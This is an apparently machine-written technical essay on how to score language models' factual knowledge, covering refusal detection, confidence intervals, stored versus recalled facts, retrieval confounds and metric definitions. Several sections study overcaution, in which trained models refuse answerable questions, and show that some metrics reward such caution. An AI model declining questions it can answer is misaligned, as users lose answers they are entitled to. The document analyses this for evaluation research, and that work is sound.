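The simplest way to detect refusals is to check replies against a list of phrases. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, use 18 phrases, including "I don't know" and "The answer is unclear." To catch other wordings, they use a model to score how close a reply is in meaning to each listed phrase, and count it as a refusal if any score exceeds 0.75. The method has trouble with replies such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was the Korean War", which opens with a listed phrase and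 then answers the question.

A model judge can grade the whole reply. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* has a separate label for refusals, so the 98.0% agreement includes them. Song and colleagues also use a model to judge both correctness and refusal, but they don't report checking its judgments against human ones.

Either method needs written rules for replies that mix an answer with doubt. Feng and colleagues instruct their grader to count a reply as an answer if it expresses doubt but then commits to one. They give quarter credit to a reply that offers several candidates without choosing one. Precision has no partial credit, so "incorrect" is the closest mark for such a reply. The table applies these rules to the question "Neil Armstrong was a pilot in which war?" and adds others for cases they don't cover.

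| Reply | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but I think the Korean War." | Correct | It commits to the right answer despite the doubt |
| "Vietnam, though I may be wrong." | Incorrect | A disclaimer doesn't withdraw the answer |
| "The Korean War or Vietnam." | Incorrect | It doesn't choose between the candidates |
| "I don't know. Many American pilots fought in the Korean War." | Refused | The second sentence doesn't answer the question |
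| Empty reply | Refused, or a technical fault | It is a refusal only if the model was set up to signal one this way |

PREM would accept the third and fourth replies because they contain "Korean", and it could also accept the empty reply. Checking for refusals before matching fixes the last two cases, but a simple phrase list would then reject the hedged correct answer in the first row. A model judge or a person should grade replies that match the answer but are also flagged as refusals.

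Confusing refusals with wrong answers doesn't affect precision, since both count as failures. The invented model from the first section has KC = 525, KI = 140 and KR = 35. If the evaluator moves ten replies from KI to KR, precision stays at 525/700, or 75.0%, but precision without refusals, KC / (KC + KI), rises from 525/665 (78.9%) to 525/655 (80.2%). Mistaking hedged correct answers for refusals does lower precision, and ten such mistakes would reduce it to 515/700, or 73.6%.

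### The interval around a score

A score from 700 questions would have come out differently with another 700 of the same kind. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance variation:

Standard error = √(Precision × (1 − Precision) / number of known questions)

For a score of 525 out of 700, or 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/700), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 3.2 points, so it runs from 71.8% to 78.2%.

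The formula works poorly when a model knows few questions. Its upper limit is 105% for the model that knew 8 questions and answered 6 correctly. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that stays between 0 and 100%, runs from 41% to 93%.

When a model answers each question several times, the evaluator should average within each question and calculate the error across questions, or use a bootstrap that resamples whole questions with all their answers. Treating ten answers to each of 700 questions as 7,000 independent results would shrink the interval to ±1.0 points, which is far too narrow because repeated answers to one question are not separate evidence about other questions. For the invented model with 828 known questions, ten answers per question reduce the standard error only from 1.6 to 1.2 points, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen.

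### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B share a list of 700 known questions, as they might if both started from the same original model. A gets 525 right (75.0%) and B gets 546 right (78.0%). If the two results were independent, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the evaluator couldn't tell which model was better.

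The results are not independent, however, because both models will tend to fail on the same hard questions. Only the questions on which they differ bear on the comparison. Let *b* be the number that only A gets right, *c* the number that only B gets right, and *n* the length of the list. Then

Standard error of the difference = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

If *b* = 20 and *c* = 41, the standard error is 1.1 points and the interval runs from 0.8 to 5.2, which favours B. If *b* = 90 and *c* = 111, the two models' scores are the same as before, but the standard error is 2.0 points and the interval includes zero. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell these cases apart, so researchers should publish the results for each question, or at least *b* and *c*.

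Kusuma and colleagues use an approximate randomization test, which also keeps the pairing. It swaps the two systems' results on randomly chosen questions, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If the swapped results rarely produce a difference as large as the real one, chance probably doesn't explain the real difference. They ran 100 trials, which is enough for a rough test at the 5% level, although thousands would take little more computing time.

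When the models have separate lists of known questions, the evaluator can resample questions from the full test set and recalculate both scores each time. Comparisons of training methods have another source of variation, because retraining the same model with a different random seed gives a slightly different result. An interval based on a single trained model does not include this variation. Kusuma and colleagues report recall, which they define as the share of answerable questions that the system gets right. For five methods, it differed by 0.2 to 0.9 points between seeds.

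### Uncertainty in the known labels

Repeating the labelling would also change the list of known questions. On a fixed test set, chance in the test answers gives the invented model's score a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and new labelling draws would raise this to about 1.2. The ordinary standard error for a random sample of questions already accounts for this independent variation, but not for errors that many labels share. An unhelpful set of worked examples or a faulty matching rule can affect hundreds of labels in the same direction.

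Some of the labels may also be wrong. Suppose that 35 of the 700 questions are on the list only because of lucky guesses or grading errors. If the model got all 35 wrong in the second pass, its precision on the other 665 would be 525/665, or 78.9%. If it got all 35 right, its precision would be 490/665, or 73.7%. Adding sampling error to each end gives a range of about 70% to 82%, compared with 72% to 78% from sampling error alone. The wider range still doesn't account for known questions that the test missed. The evaluator can repeat the labelling with new prompts to see how much the score changes, and can check some of the borderline labels by hand.

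## What the score says about facts a model holds but fails to express

The gap between a model's precision and 100% splits exactly into wrong answers and refusals:

1 − Precision = KI / known questions + KR / known questions

For the invented model with 700 known questions, the 140 wrong answers lower the score by 20 percentage points and the 35 refusals lower it by 5. If the labels and the grading are right, the model holds all 175 of these facts but failed to express them. The split doesn't show why any of these failures happened, and different causes need different fixes.

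One reason a model fails on known questions is that it holds some facts only weakly, so the right answer appears on some draws and not on others. Under a lenient labelling rule, these facts alone can produce most of the shortfall. For example, under the one-in-ten rule, the invented model used to compare labelling rules fails on about 265 of its 828 known questions. About 204 of those failures are on questions it gets right 30% of the time, 36 are on questions it almost never gets right, and only 25 are on the 500 questions it answers reliably.

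Refusals can also occur when a model holds a fact weakly, and declining to answer is then sensible. Learned caution can cause them too, because a model trained to decline the questions it failed in sampling may also decline similar questions whose answers it knows. This may be why Yang and colleagues' trained models refused some questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Fine-tuning can also make a model get a fact wrong without erasing that fact from the model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on new facts caused errors on facts the original model knew. It also cites results suggesting that a fine-tuned model may still encode information about a fact it no longer recalls. A wrong answer after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the fact.

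### Errors on facts that a model usually gets right

Changing the text around a question can make a model answer incorrectly even when it has passed a strict test of knowing the answer. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open. A question counted as known only if the model gave the reference answer in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at a temperature of 0.5. They then put new text before each known question and checked the answer again. The table gives the range of error rates across the three models.

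| Opening text | Errors on known TriviaQA questions | Errors on known Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request for help in the voice of an invented person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story, with typos, about a student who only needs to pass a test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three example questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

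These rates amount to a precision of 76% to 96% on a strict list. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when given the neutral prompt, but named the Arctic fox when instructed to be factual.

The opening text probably doesn't cause every error. A question that the model gets right 95% of the time passes the six-out-of-six test 74% of the time, and the model will still miss it 5% of the time afterwards. The neutral prompt also had three worked examples, whereas the first three openings came with one. These causes alone could produce an error rate of 4%, but they are a less convincing explanation for rates above 15%.

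Faulty questions don't explain the pattern either, because they should cause errors in every model. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists as the number of questions on both divided by the number on at least one. The models' lists of known questions overlapped by about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. Among questions that two models both knew, the overlap between their errors was only 0.1 to 0.36.

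The researchers also tried to repair the errors by adding an instruction to give factual and precise answers whatever problems the text contained. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, but at most 3.2% of the errors on questions that the model had failed in all six attempts. The difference supports the distinction between failing to express a fact and not knowing it. It is weaker evidence that the instruction itself caused the corrections, because the mildest setting had used a very similar sentence as its opening text and still produced errors. Almost any change of prompt might correct some answers to questions the model usually gets right.

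Weakly held facts can't account for all of these errors, because the model sometimes gives a wrong answer with high certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, repeated the procedure with two opening texts and measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and how much the meaning varied across sampled answers. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions counted as certain by these cut-offs.

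Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, seems to raise a model's confidence in such errors. In the base version of Mistral-7B, about 20% of the errors under one opening text had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B's certainty in its errors was the same as that of the smaller Gemma-2-9B or slightly higher.

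The confident errors also tended to recur on the same questions. When certainty was measured by token probability, Llama's confident errors on TriviaQA under the two openings overlapped by 27%, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. *HACK* (2025) generalizes the idea into a scheme that sorts errors by whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is.

How an evaluator should read KI depends on why the model answered wrongly. If the model holds the fact weakly, a second answer to the same prompt may well be right. But if the prompt has led the model to a confident error, ten more answers at a low temperature will mostly repeat it. Averaging over those answers makes the score steadier but doesn't remove the error, and only a different prompt would show that the model can do better.

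### Stored facts and recalled facts

All of the studies above decide what a model knows by asking it questions, so they can't distinguish a fact the model knows but never answers correctly from one it never learned. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a different test of whether a model has stored a fact. They gave 13 models ten questions or tasks on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight answers to each question or task at a temperature of 1.

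The researchers test whether a model encodes a fact, meaning that it has stored the fact in some form, by showing it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. For example, one passage says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name, Bobby Paterson. A second task gives the same passage but ends with a question. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right. The researchers reason that text resembling the training data gives the model its best chance of reproducing what it learned.

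The recall test removes the passage and is much stricter. It has two wordings of a direct question, which asks for the bassist, and two of a reverse question, which names the bassist and asks for the band. The model must answer each of the four wordings correctly more than half the time. It takes the test once without "thinking", the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, and once with it. The encoding test never allows thinking, because the model might then infer the answer from other facts.

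The first four columns of figures below are percentages of all facts. The last column is direct recall divided by the encoded share, which is the closest equivalent to precision.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled even with thinking | Direct recall among encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 73.6 |
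| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6.3 |

Calderon and colleagues report that the leading models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, encode 95–98% of the facts tested. These models fail to recall 26–34% of all the facts without thinking and 11–12% with it. GPT-5.2 does worse on all three measures and falls outside these ranges. For the strongest models tested, most factual errors on this material therefore come from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

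The researchers also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma3 family, facts that a model encodes but can't recall directly grow from about 14% of all facts in the smallest model to 40% in the largest. But the share of encoded facts that a model can recall directly also rises, from 6% to 47% (last column). The number of encoded facts it can't recall directly still grows because larger models encode so many more.

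One objection is that the passage may help a model guess. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and Gemma3-1B's 14% suggests that the passages seldom reveal the answer. A larger model might still guess more answers from the same clues, so the encoded share could be somewhat too high.

The recall figures are also stricter than a precision score would be, because a fact counts as a failure even if the model misses only the reverse question, which many people would never ask. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it encoded. The treatment of refusals makes the figures more lenient, because the grade for each question leaves out replies that don't attempt an answer. The failures therefore correspond to KI, and the study contains almost nothing about KR.

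### Popularity, direction and wording

Recall depends heavily on how well known a fact is. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least and most viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Page views are only a rough proxy for how often a fact occurs in training data, but that probably doesn't explain why the recall gap is so much larger than the encoding gap.

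Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5's recall fell from 82.9% on direct questions to 74% on reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models showed some drop. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to say what B is. When the questions were multiple-choice, however, the reverse versions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but can't always recall it. That seems plausible, although a faint association may be enough to pick the right answer from four options but too weak to produce it without them.

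The test set's mix of questions affects precision. Some obscure facts and reverse questions will meet the test of knowledge but fail in the second pass, which lowers the score. Others will fail in every labelling draw and drop out of the denominator. To measure the effect of direction, an evaluator should label each fact with the direct question and score the reverse one, so that the hardest cases stay in the count.

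Calderon and colleagues compared questions in the style of the source text with more natural versions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. In the earlier experiments, however, the opening texts caused errors on up to 24% of known questions. The results differ partly because the opening texts were more disruptive than a simple rewording, and partly because the studies measured different things. The 104 tests compared overall success rates, which stay the same if a new wording produces as many new correct answers as new errors. The earlier experiments began with questions the model had already answered correctly, so a change could only turn right answers into wrong ones.

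Precision is also one-sided, because it counts the known questions a model gets wrong but not the other questions it gets right. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly under each of two wordings, with 540 in common. Its accuracy is 60% under both. If the evaluator uses the first wording to list the known questions and the second to score the model, precision is 540/600, or 90%. Swapping the wordings also gives 90%, so the missing 10 points don't show that the second wording is worse.

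### What thinking recovers

Thinking narrows the gap between storage and recall, even though the questions each ask for a single fact and require no deduction. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. This difference is consistent with thinking mainly helping models reach stored facts. Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, reducing the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

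Calderon and colleagues found that, with thinking, the models trained for it became more likely to get nearly all of eight answers right. More varied answers would raise the chance of getting at least one right, but can't explain this greater consistency. But the larger Gemma3 models, which weren't trained for thinking and were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, find that reasoning helps models produce answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. They also find that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that models do not reason about stored facts as well as they could. Explicitly asking them to think step by step can improve their recall, and reinforcement learning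 can improve it further.

The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to allow thinking in each pass. By the criteria in the table, GPT-5 can recall about 84% of the facts with thinking and about 62% without it. A list of known facts made with thinking and scored without it would give a precision of roughly 74%. A list made without thinking would leave out the facts that need it, so the score would be much closer to 100%. The choice depends on whether the evaluator counts a fact as known when the model needs thinking to recall it.

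### Facts that sampling never reaches

Models may have some knowledge that no sampling test can detect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for such knowledge in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they collected a greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. If the reference answer wasn't among them, they added it by hand.

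They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

Knowledge of a question = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The result depends on which method ranks the answers. An external method uses only the model's visible output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of writing "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal method can use the numbers the network computes along the way. The researchers trained a simple classifier on other questions to estimate from these numbers whether an answer is right. If the internal method ranks answers better than every external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

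One example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Two of the six candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's generation probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and "BMW" had by far the highest probability. Asking the model to verify each answer got five pairs right, and the classifier got all eight.

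Averaged over the three models, the internal method found 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best external one. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. On 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any sample.

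Precision leaves out facts that a model holds but fails to express. If an answer is absent from 1,000 draws, its probability is below about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, and it will appear in a ten-draw test at most 3% of the time. The question goes into the unknown row, where the model's wrong answer counts as UI. If the invented model held the answers to 90 of its 300 unknown questions, it would hold 790 facts and express 525 of them, or 66.5%, but its precision would still be 75%.

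Facts that a model holds but never expresses don't lower its precision, while facts it expresses only some of the time can lower it substantially. A fact that appears in 30% of draws almost always enters the denominator under the one-in-ten rule, and then usually counts as a failure. If the model lost access to that fact entirely, its precision would go up. A high score shows that a model reliably expresses the facts that sampling can reach, but the model may still know little or hold many facts that sampling doesn't reach.

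It is uncertain how much knowledge models hold but fail to express. *Inside-Out* tested small models on hard questions, and their average accuracy was only 21% under greedy decoding. Ranking a supplied answer first is also a form of recognition, which is easier for a model than producing the answer. Calderon and colleagues think the right prompt may elicit some knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. *Inside-Out* used one wording per question, so its experiments can't rule this out.

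Drawing more samples isn't a good way to find buried facts, because it can also pick up lucky guesses. In the same experiment, the model gave at least one right answer in 1,000 samples on 44% of the questions, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing may explain some of these. If one right answer in 1,000 were enough to count a question as known, precision under greedy decoding would be about 21/44, or 48%. The set of known questions could include lucky guesses and would still omit the 9% of questions where the classifier found the answer.

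### Whether one right answer in ten counts as knowing

Critics of a lenient rule can argue that a model doesn't usefully know a fact it gives only once in ten tries. Someone who asks once has a nine in ten chance of getting a wrong answer or a refusal, and nothing in a correct reply marks it as correct. Several researchers define knowledge in ways that support this view. Calderon and colleagues require success across different wordings and directions of a question, and Simhi and colleagues required six right answers out of six in their 2024 experiments.

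The usual reply is that knowledge comes in degrees. Simhi and colleagues themselves describe a spectrum from almost no association between question and answer to a strong one, and the ranking score in *Inside-Out* can take any value from 0 to 1. Lucky guesses are rare on open questions, so even a 10% success rate suggests that training left some trace of the fact. A developer may be able to strengthen that trace more easily than teach the fact from scratch.

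The best evidence for this reply is that errors on stored facts can often be corrected. Thinking recovered 40–65% of encoded facts and far fewer of the others, and a changed prompt corrected many errors on known questions but hardly any on unknown ones. However, neither result covers the disputed cases. The prompt experiment used only questions that the model had answered correctly six times or never, and the encoding test required a majority of right answers. It has not yet been shown whether a fact that appears once in ten tries is as recoverable as one that passes these stricter tests.

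The reply also doesn't justify the lenient rule, because it is an objection to every threshold, lenient or strict. This suggests keeping each question's success rate and examining precision at different rates. "Reachable" would be a better word than "known" for a question that passes the one-in-ten rule. A precision of 68% on reachable facts is unsurprising, but the same score would be alarming on facts the model had just stated in ten out of ten attempts.

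### Why retrieval can raise the score without better expression

A system can also raise its precision by looking up answers, and FAITH includes such a step. After the trained model answers, the system finds the three most relevant passages in a Wikipedia database. A second model then uses the question, the first answer and these passages to write the final answer. Dong and colleagues trained this second model to produce the reference answer from the passages and one of the original model's sampled answers.

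Suppose the invented model's own replies don't change, and the passages supply the right answer to 100 of the 175 known questions it fails. If the second model copies those answers and keeps all the first model's correct ones, precision rises from 75.0% to 625/700, or 89.3%. The user has a better system, but the first model's know–tell gap is unchanged because the additional answers came from Wikipedia.

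The unknown questions can help show whether a gain comes from better expression or from retrieval. Better expression should mainly help with facts the model holds, while a good passage can supply an answer even if the model never learned it. A sharp rise in correct answers to unknown questions (UC) alongside correct answers to known ones (KC) would therefore suggest retrieval, though a few of the new answers might be facts the model held but had failed to express. Precision leaves out the unknown questions, so the evaluator has to look at the counts.

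A retrieved passage may help a model recall a fact it already holds, but it may also contain the answer, which the model could copy. The encoding tests in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* depend on passages aiding recall, but those passages stop before the answer. To separate recall from copying, an evaluator could delete the answer from the retrieved text and measure how much of the improvement remains. A simpler check is to score the first model's answer before the second model rewrites it, and to use that score for any claim about the know–tell gap.

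## What happens to the score when the model declines to answer

Precision counts a refusal on a known question as a failure, even if the refusal is sensible. A model therefore can't raise its score on a fixed list of known questions by declining to answer.

The invented model refuses 35 of its 700 known questions and 60 of its 300 unknown ones, for a total of 95. If it stopped refusing, it would answer 14 of those 35 known questions correctly and 21 incorrectly, and 3 of the 60 unknown questions correctly and 57 incorrectly. Suppose instead that training makes the original model cautious, so that it declines 245 known questions and 270 unknown ones.

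| | Original | Never refuses | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| KC, KI, KR | 525, 140, 35 | 539, 161, 0 | 420, 35, 245 |
| UC, UI, UR | 15, 225, 60 | 18, 282, 0 | 3, 27, 270 |
| Wrong answers (KI + UI) | 365 | 443 | 62 |
| Precision | 75.0% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Precision without refusals | 78.9% | 77.0% | 92.3% |

The model that never refuses has the highest precision but also gives the most wrong answers. Of the 78 errors it adds over the original model, 57 are on unknown questions, which precision excludes. The other 21 are on known questions that the original model declined to answer, and those refusals already counted as failures.

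The cautious model has the lowest precision, although only one in 16 of its replies is wrong, compared with more than one in three for the original. It refuses 210 more known questions than the original. Half of these refusals replace right answers, which accounts for the entire 15-point drop in precision. The other half replace wrong answers and do not change the score.

Precision without refusals, KC / (KC + KI), ranks the three models in the opposite order. The two scores differ by a single factor:

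Precision = Precision without refusals × share of known questions answered

For the cautious model, this is 0.923 × 0.65, or 60.0%. A model that answered all 700 known questions and got 280 of them wrong would also score 60.0%, with eight times as many errors on known questions. Reporting both factors lets readers tell these models apart.

On its own, however, precision without refusals rewards too much caution. Declining a question raises the expected score whenever the chance of a right answer is below the current score. The original model scores 78.9%, so it would gain by declining a question it gets right 70% of the time. A model that answered one known question correctly and declined the other 699 would score 100%. If it declined that one too, its score would be 0/0, which is undefined.

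### Declining a weakly known fact

A lenient labelling rule counts many questions as known even though the model usually gets them wrong, and "I'm not sure" may be the best reply to these. For example, the invented model used to compare labelling rules has 300 middling questions that it gets right only 30% of the time. If it declined these, it would give about 210 fewer wrong answers and 90 fewer right ones. That would probably be welcome to somebody checking the dose of a medicine, but might not be to somebody playing a quiz. The table shows how declining changes the scores under two labelling rules.

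| Right answers required out of 10 | Score | Answers everything | Declines the 300 middling questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Precision | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| 1 | Truthfulness | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| 5 | Precision | 89.6% | 87.1% |
| 5 | Truthfulness | 48.9% | 73.0% |

Under the one-in-ten rule, about 292 of the 300 refused questions count as known, so nearly all the refusals count as failures in both scores. Under the five-in-ten rule, about 255 count as unknown, and truthfulness rises by 24 points even though the model's behaviour is the same. Precision still falls a little because the other 45 count as known.

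Xue and colleagues would rather have the model answer such questions. In one example, the right answer, "The U.S.", makes up 40% of the sampled answers. They argue that training with only this share would teach the model to refuse and so lose the fact. UAlign also gives the model an estimate of semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers scatter when grouped by meaning. If the wrong answers are all different, "The U.S." is still the most common answer, and the model can reasonably give it.

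That defence depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If 40% of the samples are "The U.S." and the other 60% are all the same wrong answer, the most common answer is wrong and a refusal would be better. Whether the wrong answers are identical or scattered, the success rate is still 40%, so the question will almost certainly pass the one-in-ten test and precision will count a refusal as a failure. The score therefore suits research into how much knowledge a model can be brought to express, but it is a poor guide to whether a model declines at the right moments.

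### A formula and a commentary that disagree

In an appendix, Xue and colleagues explain that they added a truthfulness metric because using precision alone creates an "over-conservative problem". They write that methods like R-Tuning, a 2024 method that trains a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, may make a model overly conservative. They say these methods do well on precision but poorly on truthfulness.

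The printed formula implies the opposite. It has KR in the denominator, so a model that refuses too many known questions loses precision. In the example above, the cautious model scores badly on precision but beats the original model on truthfulness, 69.0% to 58.5%.

The commentary would make sense for precision without refusals, at least if the extra refusals fell mainly on known questions. For example, the cautious model might decline 60 unknown questions instead of 270 and answer the other 210 wrongly. Its precision without refusals would still be 92.3%, but its truthfulness would drop to 48.0%, which is the pattern Xue and colleagues describe.

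The UAlign paper may have left refusals out of the denominator when computing the scores and then printed a different formula, or the commentary may refer to a different metric. According to Kusuma and colleagues, the R-Tuning paper used an accuracy score similar to the share of answered questions that a model gets right, and a model can do well on such a score by refusing difficult questions. R-Tuning's published precision in the UAlign paper is lower on average than the untrained model's, so it doesn't support the commentary under either explanation.

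One of the UAlign experiments fits the printed formula better. Xue and colleagues replaced one of the two worked examples in the prompt with an unknown question answered "Sorry, I don't know." Precision fell on all four test sets for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, including from 76.2% to 69.2% for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. More refusals on known questions would explain the drop, but so would the loss of a useful worked example, and the paper gives no refusal counts that could distinguish between these explanations.

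R-Tuning probably does not always make a model conservative, either. UAlign's version trains the model to refuse a question only if all the sampled answers were wrong, so a question answered correctly in 40% of samples keeps its reference answer. Kusuma and colleagues trained their own version on 37,790 questions, of which only 1,770 were labelled unanswerable. Their published precision and recall imply that the trained model refused only about ten of the 11,266 test questions.

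Dong and colleagues use the formula as printed, so anyone who reproduces the score should count refused known questions as failures. Precision still needs a companion score because, used alone, it favors models that answer everything. This is the opposite of the reason given in the commentary.

### Other quantities called precision

Two other ratios share the name, and refusals affect each differently. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) divides right answers by answered questions, as do Kusuma and colleagues. "Accuracy on attempted questions" is a clearer name for this ratio. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) computes the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and Li and colleagues compute a similar share for unknown questions.

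| Used by | What "precision" means | Original | Never refuses | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues; Dong and colleagues | Right answers to known questions / all known questions | 75.0% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Xu and colleagues; Kusuma and colleagues | Right answers / all answered questions | 59.7% | 55.7% | 87.2% |
| Li and colleagues; Becker and colleagues | Refusals on unknown or unanswerable questions / all refusals | 63.2% | No value | 52.4% |

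The cautious model ranks last under the first definition and first under the second. Under the third, it scores lower than the original model because 245 of its 515 refusals are on known questions. The model that never refuses has no score under the third definition, which divides by the number of refusals.

#### Right answers among answered questions

Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat 7B, an older model from Meta, to prefer right answers to refusals and refusals to wrong answers. Before this training, the model answered about 98% of TriviaQA questions with no system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question); afterward, it answered about 68%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 60.2% to 73.5%, but the share of all questions it got right fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. Precision over a fixed list of known questions would probably have fallen too, because almost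 all right answers to open questions are to questions the model knows.

Many users might still prefer the trained model, because training cut wrong answers from 38.8% of all questions to 18.1%. But refusing more questions doesn't always improve accuracy on the ones attempted. Xu and colleagues also gave the untrained model Llama 2's default system prompt, which tells it, among other things, not to share false information. The model then refused about 21% of the questions and answered only 53.9% of the rest correctly. Right answers fell by 16.5 percentage points and wrong ones by just 2.5. The prompt may have made some answers worse as well as causing refusals, but the model clearly wasn't refusing mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

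Refusals can change this ratio a lot even when the number of right answers stays about the same. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-72B each got about 5% of the questions right on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gemma refused 16% of the questions and Qwen refused 74%, so accuracy on attempted questions was about 6% for Gemma and 20% for Qwen.

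Xu and colleagues treat honesty as a classification problem: the model should answer the questions it has enough knowledge for and refuse the rest. In principle, precision is then the share of answered questions that the model has the knowledge to answer. They can't observe that knowledge directly, so they count right answers instead. For the original invented model, that gives 540/905, or 59.7%. Counting the answered questions labeled as known gives 665/905, or 73.5%. The model got 140 of those 665 questions wrong, and counting only right answers treats these errors as missing knowledge, so it can't detect a know–tell gap.

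They also point out that the matching recall can't be observed. Recall would be the share of questions the model could answer that it does answer, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model would have been right. A separate labelling pass can estimate it. By UAlign's labels, the original model in the invented example answers 665 of its 700 known questions, or 95.0%, and the cautious one answers 455, or 65.0%. These figures depend on the accuracy of the labels, and the labelling pass has to draw answers from the model even on questions it would normally decline.

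#### Refusals on unanswerable questions

Becker and colleagues study ways to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model to state facts it never learned. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, checks each claim in the training answers and removes those that the model can't consistently recall before fine-tuning. If too little remains to answer the question, the method replaces the answer with a refusal.

The trained models' refusals were tested on balanced sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one set, RefuNQ, the unanswerable questions are ordinary questions with nouns replaced by made-up concepts. The table compares Recall Rewrite with standard fine-tuning on this set. The last row shows what a model would score by refusing every question.

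| | Refusals on unanswerable questions / all refusals ("precision") | Unanswerable questions refused ("recall") | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 67.7% | 50.7% | 58.0% |
| Recall Rewrite | 62.6% | 79.1% | 69.9% |
| Refuses everything | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. Recall Rewrite has the best F1 of the six methods tested, but the published figures imply that it refused about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24% with standard fine-tuning. On this set, refusing every question would earn a higher F1 than any method except Recall Rewrite. A high F1 therefore doesn't show that a model can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Precision over known questions would help because it falls with every needless refusal.

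Becker and colleagues also use FActScore, a 2023 measure of "factual precision" for longer texts. It splits a text into single claims and computes the share that a reference source supports. Their version counts a refusal as fully supported. Asked for biographies of 500 people, the Recall Rewrite model refused 252 times and scored 76.4%, while the model with standard fine-tuning refused four times and scored 34.1%. Without the refusals, Recall Rewrite's average would be about 52%, still a clear improvement, although the biographies it did write may have been the easier ones. The number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and Becker and colleagues attribute the higher score to a more conservative policy on when to respond.

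#### The same ratio under another name

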